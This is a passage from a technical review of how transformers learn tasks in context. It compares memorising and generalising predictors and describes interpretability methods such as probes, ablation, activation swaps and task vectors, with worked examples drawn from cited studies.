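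Both predictors use the context, since both estimates would be negative if the example outputs were. On the new task, more examples bring ridge regression closer to the correct answer because it learns the task from them. The memorising predictor only recognises stored tasks, so more examples increase its confidence in the wrong answer. On the familiar task, the memorising predictor has the advantage because it needs only one example.

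After one example of the new task, the memorising predictor gives 1.93 for a query of x = 2, and ridge regression gives 0.80. If a model answers 0.9, its squared distance is 1.06 from the memorising predictor and 0.01 from ridge regression, so its answer looks like task learning.

### The task-diversity threshold

In the main experiment, Raventós and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on tasks with 8 dimensions, up to 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers, like the memorising predictor, performed nearly perfectly on training tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of training tasks increased, they became more like ridge regression, even though the memorising predictor would have given a lower training error.

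This change was gradual, but varying the amount of training revealed a sharper boundary between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) training tasks. With 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks, longer training moved the network's answers away from ridge regression, as one would expect if more sequences per task make a network memorise more. With 2¹⁵ tasks or more, longer training moved the answers closer to ridge regression. The boundary was the same whether the researchers doubled the number of training steps or the number of sequences per step.

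They also tested tasks midway between two training tasks. A transformer trained on 32 tasks did no better on these than the memorising predictor, while one trained on 2¹⁵ tasks matched ridge regression.

The transformer might also have succeeded by memorising the training tasks imprecisely. To test this, the researchers built a blurred memorising predictor, which replaces each stored task with a range of similar ones, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. With a moderate number of tasks, the transformer still outperformed this predictor, so imprecise memory of this kind cannot fully explain its success.

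The threshold depends on the problem and the network:

| Setting | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|
| 8, 16 or 32 dimensions | about 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ or 2¹⁶ tasks |
| Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | lower, but with less accurate predictions |
| Small network with four layers | between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks |
| More layers or width in the small network | higher |
| More width in the eight-layer network | little or no change |

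The first row is the most surprising because the threshold only doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, even though the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that number. The results for small networks suggest that capacity matters, since a network that can store more tasks needs more of them before it stops memorising.

### A mixture that trades fit against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues express the blends they found in small transformers as a formula, with ridge regression as the generalising predictor in regression tasks:

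answer = p·(memorising answer) + (1 − p)·(generalising answer),

p = 1/(1 + e^(−η)),

η = γN^(1−α)(L_gen − L_mem) − ln 2·(C_mem^β − C_gen^β).

The quantities in the last line are as follows.

- **N** is the number of training steps.
- **L_gen** and **L_mem** are the two predictors' average losses on the training tasks. The memorising predictor normally has the lower loss, so evidence in its favour grows with N.
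- **C_mem** and **C_gen** measure complexity as the size in bits of each predictor's compressed code and stored data. C_mem grows with the number of training tasks, because the memorising predictor needs a table of them.
- **α**, **β** and **γ** are fitted numbers. They control how quickly evidence accumulates and how much complexity counts.

Early in training, the complexity term outweighs the loss term and favours the generalising predictor. The loss term later becomes the larger of the two, which would explain why in-context learning can fade. The evidence term has the same form as in Bigelow and colleagues' equation for flipped labels, except that in their equation N is the number of demonstrations.

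The two predictors have equal weight when η = 0, which gives

N* = [ln 2·(C_mem^β − C_gen^β) / (γ(L_gen − L_mem))]^(1/(1−α)).

If α = 0.5, doubling the complexity term quadruples the training time before memorisation takes over. Adding tasks also brings the two losses closer together, which delays the change further.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the account on regression, classification and a game in which a network sees balls drawn from one of M urns and predicts the colour of the next one. They ran 72 sets of experiments, each with 11 training runs. Within each set, they fitted the three numbers to 80 per cent of the combinations of task count and training time and kept the rest for validation. As in regression, the fit was close in the other two settings, with an average agreement of 0.92 in classification and an average rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn game.

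A close fit to the answers is easy to achieve where the two predictors nearly agree. The fitted p is better evidence because it correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with a separate measure of which predictor the network was closer to. However, the fits cover only sequences from the training tasks, so it remains unknown whether the same mixture predicts answers on new tasks, where the two explanations differ most.

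The complexity measure is the weakest part. In three classification conditions with few tasks, the code for the two predictors compressed to about the same size, but the transformers strongly tended to memorise. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalising code by five in those conditions to improve the fit. So although the mixture describes the answers well, compressed code size is only a rough guide to what is simple for a transformer.

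### Whether generalisation lasts

Raventós and colleagues concluded that, above the threshold, further training brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this with a measure of relative distance,

d_rel = ½[1 + (d(f, gen) − d(f, mem)) / d(gen, mem)],

which is 0 for a network that matches the generalising predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorising predictor. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network approached both predictors, but it approached the memorising one faster.

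For example, suppose the predictors are 5 units apart. If a network's distance from the generalising predictor falls from 4 to 3 and its distance from the memorising predictor falls from 8 to 5, d_rel rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The network becomes more accurate on new tasks and also relatively more like a memoriser. A tester should report the absolute distances too, because the improvement on new tasks can't be seen from relative distance alone. The runs used far fewer tasks than Raventós and colleagues' main threshold, and for most of them the eventual return to memorisation is a forecast.

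*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* studies two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of each state depends on the state before it. The results suggest two thresholds in the number of training chains. With fewer than about 94, the networks memorised the chains without first learning to predict new ones well. Between about 94 and 7,000, they generalised first and memorised later. Above about 7,000, they seemed unable to memorise the chains at all.

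Learning speed sets the lower threshold. Slowing the generalising part of the network roughly doubled this threshold, and speeding up memorisation by supplying each chain's identity raised it tenfold. The upper threshold is less certain because it is an extrapolation from how long memorisation took with fewer chains. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains memorised, gave about 5,000 chains.

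Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived the timing from the data instead of fitting it. Their task resembles the urn game. Each document contains T words drawn at random from one of M topics, and the vocabulary has V words. The generalising predictor gives a word that has occurred c times among the first t words a probability of

(c + 1)/(t + V).

The memorising predictor weights the M stored topics by how well they fit. A learner that makes the best possible use of N training documents has an average loss above that predictor's of approximately

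M(V − 1)/(2NT)

when N is large. With 512 topics, 32 words in the vocabulary and 128 words per document, this is 62/N. The excess is about 0.1 after 620 documents and 0.01 after 6,200.

Doubling the number of topics doubles the number of documents needed to memorise them, but doesn't change the number needed to learn the generalising predictor, which does not depend on the topics. With enough topics, generalising therefore takes fewer documents than memorising. Trained transformers followed these predictions closely with no fitted parameters, which is stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But N here counts different documents, not training steps, so the result does not directly replace the formula for N*.

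Properties of the training tasks other than their number also matter. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* writes the memorising predictor for regression as a sum of increasingly complex terms. The simplest terms depend on the average and spread of the training tasks, and together they approximate ridge regression. Later terms depend on finer details of the task distribution. A learner that acquires the simple terms first will generalise before it memorises, so in this setting a model generalises when it underfits the memorising predictor.

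In one experiment, researchers trained 12-layer transformers on three sets of 256 tasks. The sets differed mainly in kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur. Transformers trained on ordinary random tasks first generalised and then memorised. Reducing the excess kurtosis to 30% of its original value delayed memorisation, and removing it kept the network's predictions close to those of ridge regression throughout training.

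In a more extreme case, a simpler network with fixed internal features learned to generalise from only four tasks in three dimensions, arranged like the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and had not memorised them after a billion training sequences. A tester therefore cannot assume that a network trained on only a few tasks is recognising them.

### Contexts that separate the predictors

A model's closeness to an ideal predictor is informative only where the predictors disagree. After ten examples of the familiar task in the table above, the two predictors' estimates differ by 0.02, which ordinary errors could easily obscure. After ten examples of the new task, they differ by 0.51. Before running the model, the tester should measure the distance between the ideal predictors on each context and choose contexts where it is large, which serve the same purpose as crossed items.

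The answers of memorising and generalising predictors can also become more alike as the number of training tasks grows, because a new task is then more likely to resemble one seen in training. With 8 dimensions this happens slowly. At Raventós and colleagues' threshold, the memorising predictor was still much worse than ridge regression on new tasks, so their comparison could distinguish the two. In the Markov chain experiments, by contrast, networks trained on many chains at first resembled both a memorising and a generalising predictor, because both predictors gave nearly equal probabilities to every state.

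Two predictors can give the same average answer but assign very different probabilities to the possible answers. In the one-dimensional case, both predictors estimate w = 0 before the first example. The memorising predictor gives probability only to w = +1 and w = −1, while under ridge regression values near 0 are the most likely.

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) describes two learners whose average predictions still match after they see an example, the input (1, 1) with the output 1. One learner starts from a normal distribution over both coefficients, and the other expects some coefficients to be almost zero. Both then estimate the coefficients as (0.5, 0.5) on average, so both predict 0 for the input (1, −1). The squared distance between their average predictions therefore doesn't show that the first learner's probabilities have one peak at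 0, while the second's have two peaks, one on either side of 0.

Their alternative is to recover the model's distribution over possible tasks. They have the model continue a sequence many times, feeding each output back into the context, and estimate the task from each completed sequence. The spread of the estimates approximates the model's uncertainty about the task. Starting from an empty context shows the distribution before the model has seen any examples.

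In the urn game, this method showed the shift from memorising to generalising as the number of urns increased, but comparing predictions at the same context length did not. In regression with eight training tasks, the recovered estimates matched the memorising predictor on familiar tasks but matched neither predictor on new ones. Aswadi and colleagues do not know whether the network was using another strategy or whether their method failed there. The method assumes that the model's continuations eventually behave as if the order of the examples did not matter, which is hard to verify for a trained network.

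### Strategies missing from the list

A comparison between two predictors measures which is closer to the model, even if the model uses neither. A network that ignores the examples and always applies the average training task could be equally far from both, and d_rel would then be 0.5, the same value as for an even mixture. Wurgaft and colleagues found that regression networks can behave this way early in training, so they left out the period before a mixture of their two predictors fitted well. Leaving it out is reasonable for a claim about later training, but it means that the high overall fit doesn't show that the two predictors were sufficient throughout training.

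The tester can check for a missing strategy by finding the mixture of ideal predictors that comes closest to the model's answers and reporting the remaining error. If that error is much larger than the difference between repeated training runs, the list of predictors is probably incomplete. Adding simple predictors, such as one that ignores the context, may then identify what is missing.

The study of Markov chains compared the networks with four predictors. Two rely on how often single states occur, and two on which state follows which. In each pair, one predictor chooses among stored chains and the other estimates a new one. Early in training, the networks matched the predictor that estimates a new chain from the frequencies of single states. A tester with only the two predictors that use pairs of states could not have identified this stage.

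The tester also has to check what "memorising" means for the task. In regression, it means task recognition. In Wurgaft and colleagues' classification task, however, the memorising predictor recalls the query's label and ignores the context, so a network that matches this predictor is using a memorised association.

### The same answers from different mechanisms

A model can match an ideal predictor's answers without doing the same calculation. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* found that its networks normally predicted new chains by locating earlier occurrences of the current state and averaging what followed them. To predict memorised chains, they combined information from the whole sequence into a summary that identified the chain.

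The researchers then forced the second attention layer to attend equally to every position, which prevented the matching. With a large enough internal representation and enough training chains, the networks still learned to predict new chains, but they did so from a summary of the sequence. Two different mechanisms had produced nearly identical answers. Similarly, a transformer whose answers match ridge regression may not be computing the matrix inverse in the ridge formula.

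### Tasks without an ideal predictor

This method requires knowing the possible tasks and their probabilities. In regression, the experimenter chose both. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a language corpus into tasks or measure their diversity. Nobody can therefore write down the memorising predictor for a large language model, and a threshold of 2¹⁵ regression tasks is weak evidence of how many tasks such a model needs.

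A tester can still use the method on a small artificial task within a prompt, such as labelling binary strings, with one predictor for each candidate rule. The comparison can show which of those rules best describes the model's answers, but not whether the model learned the rule from the prompt or recognised it from training, because that depends on what the training data contained.

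## Checking the explanation inside the model

If the task in the demonstrations is to name colours and a model answers "fruit" for an apple, it may have failed to work out the task, or worked it out but failed to apply it. The wrong answer alone does not show which happened, and a right answer is ambiguous too. Measurements inside the model, such as Gerigk and colleagues' action margin, can sometimes separate these cases.

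The four common tools in the table require access to the model's internal activity, so independent researchers can normally use them only on models whose weights are public.

| Tool | What the tester does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | trains a classifier to read the task from the internal activity | the information is present |
| Removal (ablation) | disables a component and reruns the prompt | the component contributes to the answer |
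| Swap (activation patching) | copies activity from one run into another | the copied activity can change the answer |
| Task vector | puts activity from a run with demonstrations into a run without them | that activity is enough to start the task |

### Reading out the task with a probe

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property of the prompt from the model's internal state. The tester runs the model on many prompts whose task is known and saves the state, a list of numbers, at one layer and position. The tester then trains the classifier on some of these states and tests it on the rest.

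*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) probed Gemma 3 models on 14 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms. The prompts marked each question with "Q:" and each answer with "A:". Once the prompt contained a complete example, the probes identified the task almost perfectly at every "Q:" and "A:", compared with 7 per cent accuracy from guessing. Some tasks used distinctive words, so a probe could have identified them from vocabulary alone, but accuracy stayed high for a subset of tasks that shared a vocabulary.

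A probe cannot show that the model uses what the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a state can contain information that is left over from earlier processing and never used by later layers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count at the objects' positions, but swapping the activity there did not affect the model's answer. In the middle layers, swaps at those positions changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that a position doesn't matter.

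*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates information that a probe can detect in a model's activity from information that affects the model's output. The study split the activity into features and ranked them twice, by their weight in a truth-detecting probe and by their influence on the output. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed the output much more often than removing the same number of features that ranked highly only on the probe list.

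### A model that infers the task but applies it badly

Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, tested whether forcing a model to infer the task would help it on new data. They suspected that ordinary transformers take a shortcut by comparing the query directly with the examples. Their alternative has two parts. One network compresses the examples into a short list of numbers, z, and a second network receives only z and the query x:

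answer = g(x, z).

All information about the task has to pass through the bottleneck z. In linear regression, for example, z should contain the coefficients. The researchers trained both designs on regression, classification and reasoning problems, then tested them on unfamiliar data. The regression and classification queries had three times the spread of those used in training, and the reasoning tasks combined familiar elements in new ways.

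The bottleneck gave no significant advantage, and in regression the ordinary transformer did slightly better on the new data. But the first network had usually inferred the task. In most cases, a linear probe recovered the true task variable from z, much more accurately than a probe on the raw examples. Explicitly training the network to put the true variable into z hardly helped. Replacing the second network with the correct function, such as the product of coefficients and inputs, greatly improved performance on new data.

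A model may infer the task correctly and still fail on new data. Suppose the slope is 2 and all training inputs lie between −2 and 2. For an input of 6, the right answer is 12. The first network might store the slope correctly while the second, which never learned to multiply outside the training range, answers 7. A tester who saw only the answer might wrongly conclude that the model had not inferred the slope.

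When Mittal and colleagues edited z to represent a different task, the second network's answers changed as the new task required. The network had learned an imperfect way of combining the task with the query. Nonlinear regression was an exception, because even the correct function performed poorly there. The task variable was a whole set of network weights, which was probably too hard to infer from the examples.

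### Scoring heads for recognition and learning

Each attention layer contains several heads, which work separately and add their outputs to the state. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for heads that support task recognition and others that support task learning.

Their scores are based on how a language model chooses a word. Each word y in the vocabulary has a list of numbers, u_y, and the model multiplies the final state by u_y to get the word's score. A head with output a therefore directly adds a·u_y to that score. An earlier method identified recognition heads by the total they added to the scores of all the label words, and learning heads by the amount they added to the score of the right label. But a head can raise the scores of the right and wrong labels equally, which does not help the model choose between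 them. A head might also raise the scores of related labels, such as "favourable", that the prompt does not contain.

Let U be a matrix with one column u_y for each label in the prompt. The projection

P = U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ

keeps the part of a head's output that lies in the space spanned by the label words. The scores are

recognition score = ‖Pa‖,

learning score = average over wrong labels y′ of a·(u_right − u_y′) / ‖Pa‖.

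The first measures how much of the output concerns the labels, and the second measures how strongly that part favours the right label over the others.

In an example with two labels, u_positive = (1, 0, 0), u_negative = (0, 1, 0) and the correct label is "positive". A head with output (3, 3, 1) has a recognition score of √(3² + 3²) = 4.2 and a learning score of (3 − 3)/4.2 = 0. A head with output (1, −1, 4) has a recognition score of √(1² + (−1)²) = 1.4 and a learning score of (1 − (−1))/1.4 = 1.4. The earlier method would have ranked the first head higher for learning, because the first head adds 3 to the correct label and the second adds 1.

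### Removing the heads

A tester removes a head by setting its output to zero or replacing it with the head's average output on other prompts. Yang and colleagues, working mainly with Llama 3 8B, removed the top 3 per cent of heads of each type and averaged the results over seven classification datasets. They measured accuracy and the recognition ratio, which is the share of answers that match any label in the prompt.

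Removing the top recognition heads lowered the recognition ratio from nearly 100 to about 20 per cent, and accuracy fell with it. Removing the top learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30 per cent but the recognition ratio by only about 10 per cent. Some of the first effect is expected, because the recognition heads were chosen for writing in the direction of the label words and so should matter for producing them. The second result is more informative because the model still mostly gave valid labels but chose the wrong ones more often.

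Two changes to the prompt supported the distinction between recognition heads and learning heads. Scrambling the letters of the demonstration texts left no mapping to learn, and removing the learning heads then made little difference. When the labels were replaced with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", removing the original recognition heads did much less harm. This second result is somewhat surprising because recognition heads were more consistent across datasets than learning heads, and heads that work for many sets of labels might be expected to work for "0" and "1" too.

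Yang, Cho and Inoue define recognition as finding the set of labels. Pan and colleagues define it more broadly, as identifying a familiar task and then being able to apply what the model already knows. A model with recognition alone would choose between "positive" and "negative" at random under the narrower definition, but could classify most reviews correctly under the broader one. A head that carries a sentiment judgement learned in training would therefore count as a learning head under Yang, Cho and Inoue's definition, so their learning score does not show that the model learned a new mapping from the demonstrations. Calculating the score on prompts with flipped labels would help to distinguish such a mapping from a judgement learned in training.

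### Induction heads and label copying

An induction head finds an earlier match for the current item and copies the item that followed that match. After "lemon, yellow, coin, silver, lemon", it would make "yellow" a more likely prediction. Researchers have often treated these heads as central to in-context learning.

Yang, Cho and Inoue found that induction heads overlapped with recognition heads far more than with learning heads. On average, the top tenth of induction heads ranked around the top 20 per cent for recognition and the top 50 per cent for learning. A random selection would also average about 50 per cent, so there was little sign of a link with learning. Removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing recognition heads.

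The format of the prompts helps to explain this. Every review ends with "Sentiment:", so an induction head at the final colon finds all the earlier colons and copies the labels after them, whichever reviews they belong to. This gives the model the possible labels but not the right one. In the Markov chain experiments of *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, the current item determines what comes next, so an induction head can predict a new chain. Finding an induction head in a model does not show whether it predicts the right answer or only supplies the possible labels.

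### When other components compensate

Removing a component can make it look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which a later layer appeared to compensate when researchers removed a layer of attention heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this effect for individual heads in several models. Many heads in later layers showed it, although the compensation was incomplete.

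The measurement compares a head's direct contribution to the answer's score with the drop in that score when the head is removed. If a head adds 2 points to the right word's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, changes elsewhere in the model have made up the other 1.5. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that the head was unimportant. A large drop can also be misleading, because removing heads may damage the model in general. Yang, Cho and Inoue controlled for this by removing equal numbers of randomly chosen heads.

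### Swapping activity between runs

A swap is the internal equivalent of a crossed item. The tester runs the model on a source prompt and saves its activity at one point, then runs it on a target prompt and replaces the activity at that point with the saved copy.

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, used swaps to test whether models first infer an answer and then put it into words. In one example, the source prompt uses the labels "true" and "false", and the model answers "true". The target prompt replaces "true" with "cat" and "false" with "dog", and has a different query, to which the model normally answers "dog". The researchers copied the state at the last position from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time. If that state contains the inferred answer but not yet its wording, the target run should produce "cat",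 which neither run would produce on its own.

These are the results for Gemma 7B on MultiNLI, a sentence-inference dataset.

| Layer of the swap | Usual answer after the swap | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–17 | dog | the copied state does not yet contain a usable answer |
| 18–20 | cat | it contains the answer but not the wording |
| 21–27 | increasingly true | it contains the source prompt's wording as well |

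In the middle range, nearly all sets of labels gave the predicted answer at least 70 per cent of the time. Similar patterns appeared in three other models with up to 70 billion weights, and on sentiment and news topics. These results support Li, Hou and colleagues' suggestion that a model can classify a review in the familiar way and then translate the result into a new label.

The copied state might instead have contained only a description of the source query, which the later layers then judged. To check this, Tao and colleagues gave the two prompts different tasks as well as different queries, so that the predicted answer depended on the source prompt's task. In all but one setting, the model still gave the predicted answer much more often than the 50 per cent expected by chance, and did so at layers early enough to support the original interpretation. The rates varied between tasks, so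 this evidence is weaker than that from the first experiment. Neither experiment shows how the model reaches its judgement, which could come from a shortcut.

### A task summary in a small transformer

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* identified complete circuits in two-layer networks. The researchers treated each network as components joined by connections. They replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average over many sequences and measured how much the prediction changed. The connections that mattered formed four circuits, one for each strategy already found by comparing the networks with ideal predictors.

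The circuit for memorised chains first represents every pair of neighbouring states as a list of numbers, λ. It then averages these lists and combines the average with the current state:

φ = average of λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) over the sequence,

prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ).

If φ identifies the chain, copying it into another sequence should change the task but not the current state. When φ from a sequence of chain B was copied into a network reading a sequence from chain A, the network kept the current state but predicted the next one using B's transition probabilities. The probe also supports this account of φ, since the information in φ about the chain's identity rose during training towards its maximum of log₂K bits for K chains, or 6 bits for 64 chains.

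### Swaps that create unnatural states

An intervention can produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model never normally uses. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, build a three-unit network that outputs class A when its total activity is above zero. The intervention takes a state from class B and adds the average difference between the classes, which should change the output to A.

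| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B example, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B example, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifted examples count as class A, but the first does so only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input, so this success does not show how the network normally recognises A. Grant and colleagues found that several common interventions also pushed states outside their natural range in real models. This can be harmless if the unusual part does not affect later layers.

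One precaution is to measure how far the altered state lies from ordinary ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its altered states stayed within the variation between normal runs in both direction and size. But Liu and Chen (2026) showed in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that passing a distance check is weak reassurance. In four language models, they planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. In a pronoun task, among interventions that gave the expected answer, two standard distance measures were worse than chance at identifying those that had used a planted pathway.

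Their alternative limits later units' activity to the range seen in natural runs and measures how much of the decision disappears. This worked well when a pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range, but unreliably when only their combined activity was unusual.

The risk was greatest for interventions trained to produce the expected answer. In the pronoun task, when the researchers trained such interventions on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81 to 100 per cent of the successes depended mainly on those pathways. Unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models showed almost no sign of this. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of one group of successes looked suspicious, but Liu and Chen had barred those interventions from using the genuine signal. Tao and colleagues' swaps carry less risk because each copied state came whole from a natural run, although its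 combination with the target prompt was still unusual.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining swaps with removals, swaps of unrelated states, and new families of prompts. A claim is stronger if copying a state restores the behaviour, removing it destroys the behaviour, and copying an unrelated state does neither.

### Starting a task without demonstrations

A task vector is a hidden state that a tester takes from a prompt with demonstrations and puts into a prompt without them. For antonyms, the first prompt might be "hot → cold, up → down, day →". The tester saves the state at the last arrow in a middle layer, then gives the model only "big →" and replaces the state at that arrow with the saved one. If the model answers "small", the saved state was enough to make it do the task without demonstrations.

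The source prompt should end with an unrelated query, so that the vector cannot contain the test answer. Li, Campbell and colleagues chose the best layer using 50 queries and tested on the others. The tester then compares accuracy with no demonstrations, with a task vector but no demonstrations, and with full demonstrations. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a task vector raised Llama 13B's average accuracy without demonstrations from 10.3 to 72.3 per cent.

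Probes decoded the task at every formatting item, but Li, Campbell and colleagues found that in most tasks only the state at the colon just before the answer worked as a task vector, meaning that it restored the task when copied to the matching place in a new prompt. States from the other items restored almost nothing when copied this way. Some of them worked partially when copied to the answer's colon instead, so they did contain some usable task information.

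A task vector can fail even when the model has inferred the task. On two counting tasks, the models improved with more demonstrations, but vectors taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy. The models may spread such tasks over several positions or layers. When a prompt combined different tasks in one answer, the vector usually supported only the first.

Dong and colleagues found a clearer limit with two-way mappings, in which a prompt mixes examples such as "a → A" and "B → b". The table gives Llama 7B's percentage accuracy, first with ten demonstrations and then with a task vector.

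| Mapping | Forwards | Backwards | Both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100 / 91 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 55 |
| English to Italian | 84 / 78 | 82 / 74 | 70 / 47 |
| Singular to plural | 88 / 78 | 94 / 89 | 76 / 51 |

The vector works for each direction separately but not when a task mixes the two. In the letter task, the model produced the right letter but not reliably in the right case. Dong and colleagues propose that a task vector acts like a single demonstration that blends all the original ones. In a simplified transformer, one demonstration can supply only a mapping of the form W = uvᵀ. Since Wx = (v·x)u, every output lies along u. If W turns x into y and y back into x, both must lie along u, which is possible only if y = x or y = −x. The vector worked on the two tasks that resemble these exceptions, scoring 98 per cent on copying (y = x) and 73 per cent on antonyms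 (y = −x).

A task vector can also restore accuracy without carrying a newly learned rule. Yang, Cho and Inoue built task vectors from the outputs of particular heads. In classification, vectors from recognition heads restored accuracy to about the level reached with demonstrations, while those from learning heads helped less. The models could evidently judge the texts already and mainly lacked the set of allowed labels. Vectors from learning heads worked better for writing reviews with a given sentiment, a task with no fixed set of labels. Abstract labels would better test whether a vector carries a newly learned rule.

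### Context heads and memory heads

Researchers have also looked for components that influence whether a model follows a passage or a memorised fact when the two conflict. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) proposed that some attention heads promote the memorised answer and others promote the answer in the passage. Removing one group shifted models towards the answer promoted by the other.

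Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that these roles depend on the prompt. They asked a Gemma model for capital cities after giving it either a one-sentence false claim or a coherent false passage. The table shows four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer after a single sentence. Each figure is the change in that probability.

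| Head (layer, number) | Single false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

The effect reversed for two of the four heads. A tester who used only single sentences would give these heads a label that is wrong for longer passages. Fouilhé and colleagues note that intervening on a single head may therefore not steer a model reliably.

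The effects of removing components separately also do not add up when they are removed together. With coherent passages, removing the most effective component raised the probability of the memorised answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14, perhaps because changes in early layers alter what later components do. Li, Chen and Tong's steering method uses only heads whose effect has the same direction in every type of conflict. It records their outputs in a first run and adds scaled copies of them in a second.

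Tracing a route through the model can be more informative than naming heads. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models that read text and images a false statement about a building, then asked which country the building was in. They used only buildings that the model could identify and match to the right country without the false statement. Gemma 3 12B gave the memorised answer 2.2 per cent of the time when the prompt named the building and 83.0 per cent of the time when it showed a picture.

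The gap between names and pictures could arise because recall is weaker for names, or because the false statement suppresses recall for names but not for pictures. Paraselli and colleagues prevented the positions that represent the building from attending to the false statement. For named buildings, this shifted the model strongly towards the memorised answer. When they repeated the test but restored the normal output of the layers that retrieve facts, most of the shift disappeared, which showed that the statement had been suppressing recall. For pictures, neither step had much effect, probably because the model identifies a pictured building too late for the suppression to work. The researchers traced this route only in the smaller model of each family and for the questions with the largest gaps. Gemma 3 27B had almost no gap between names and pictures.
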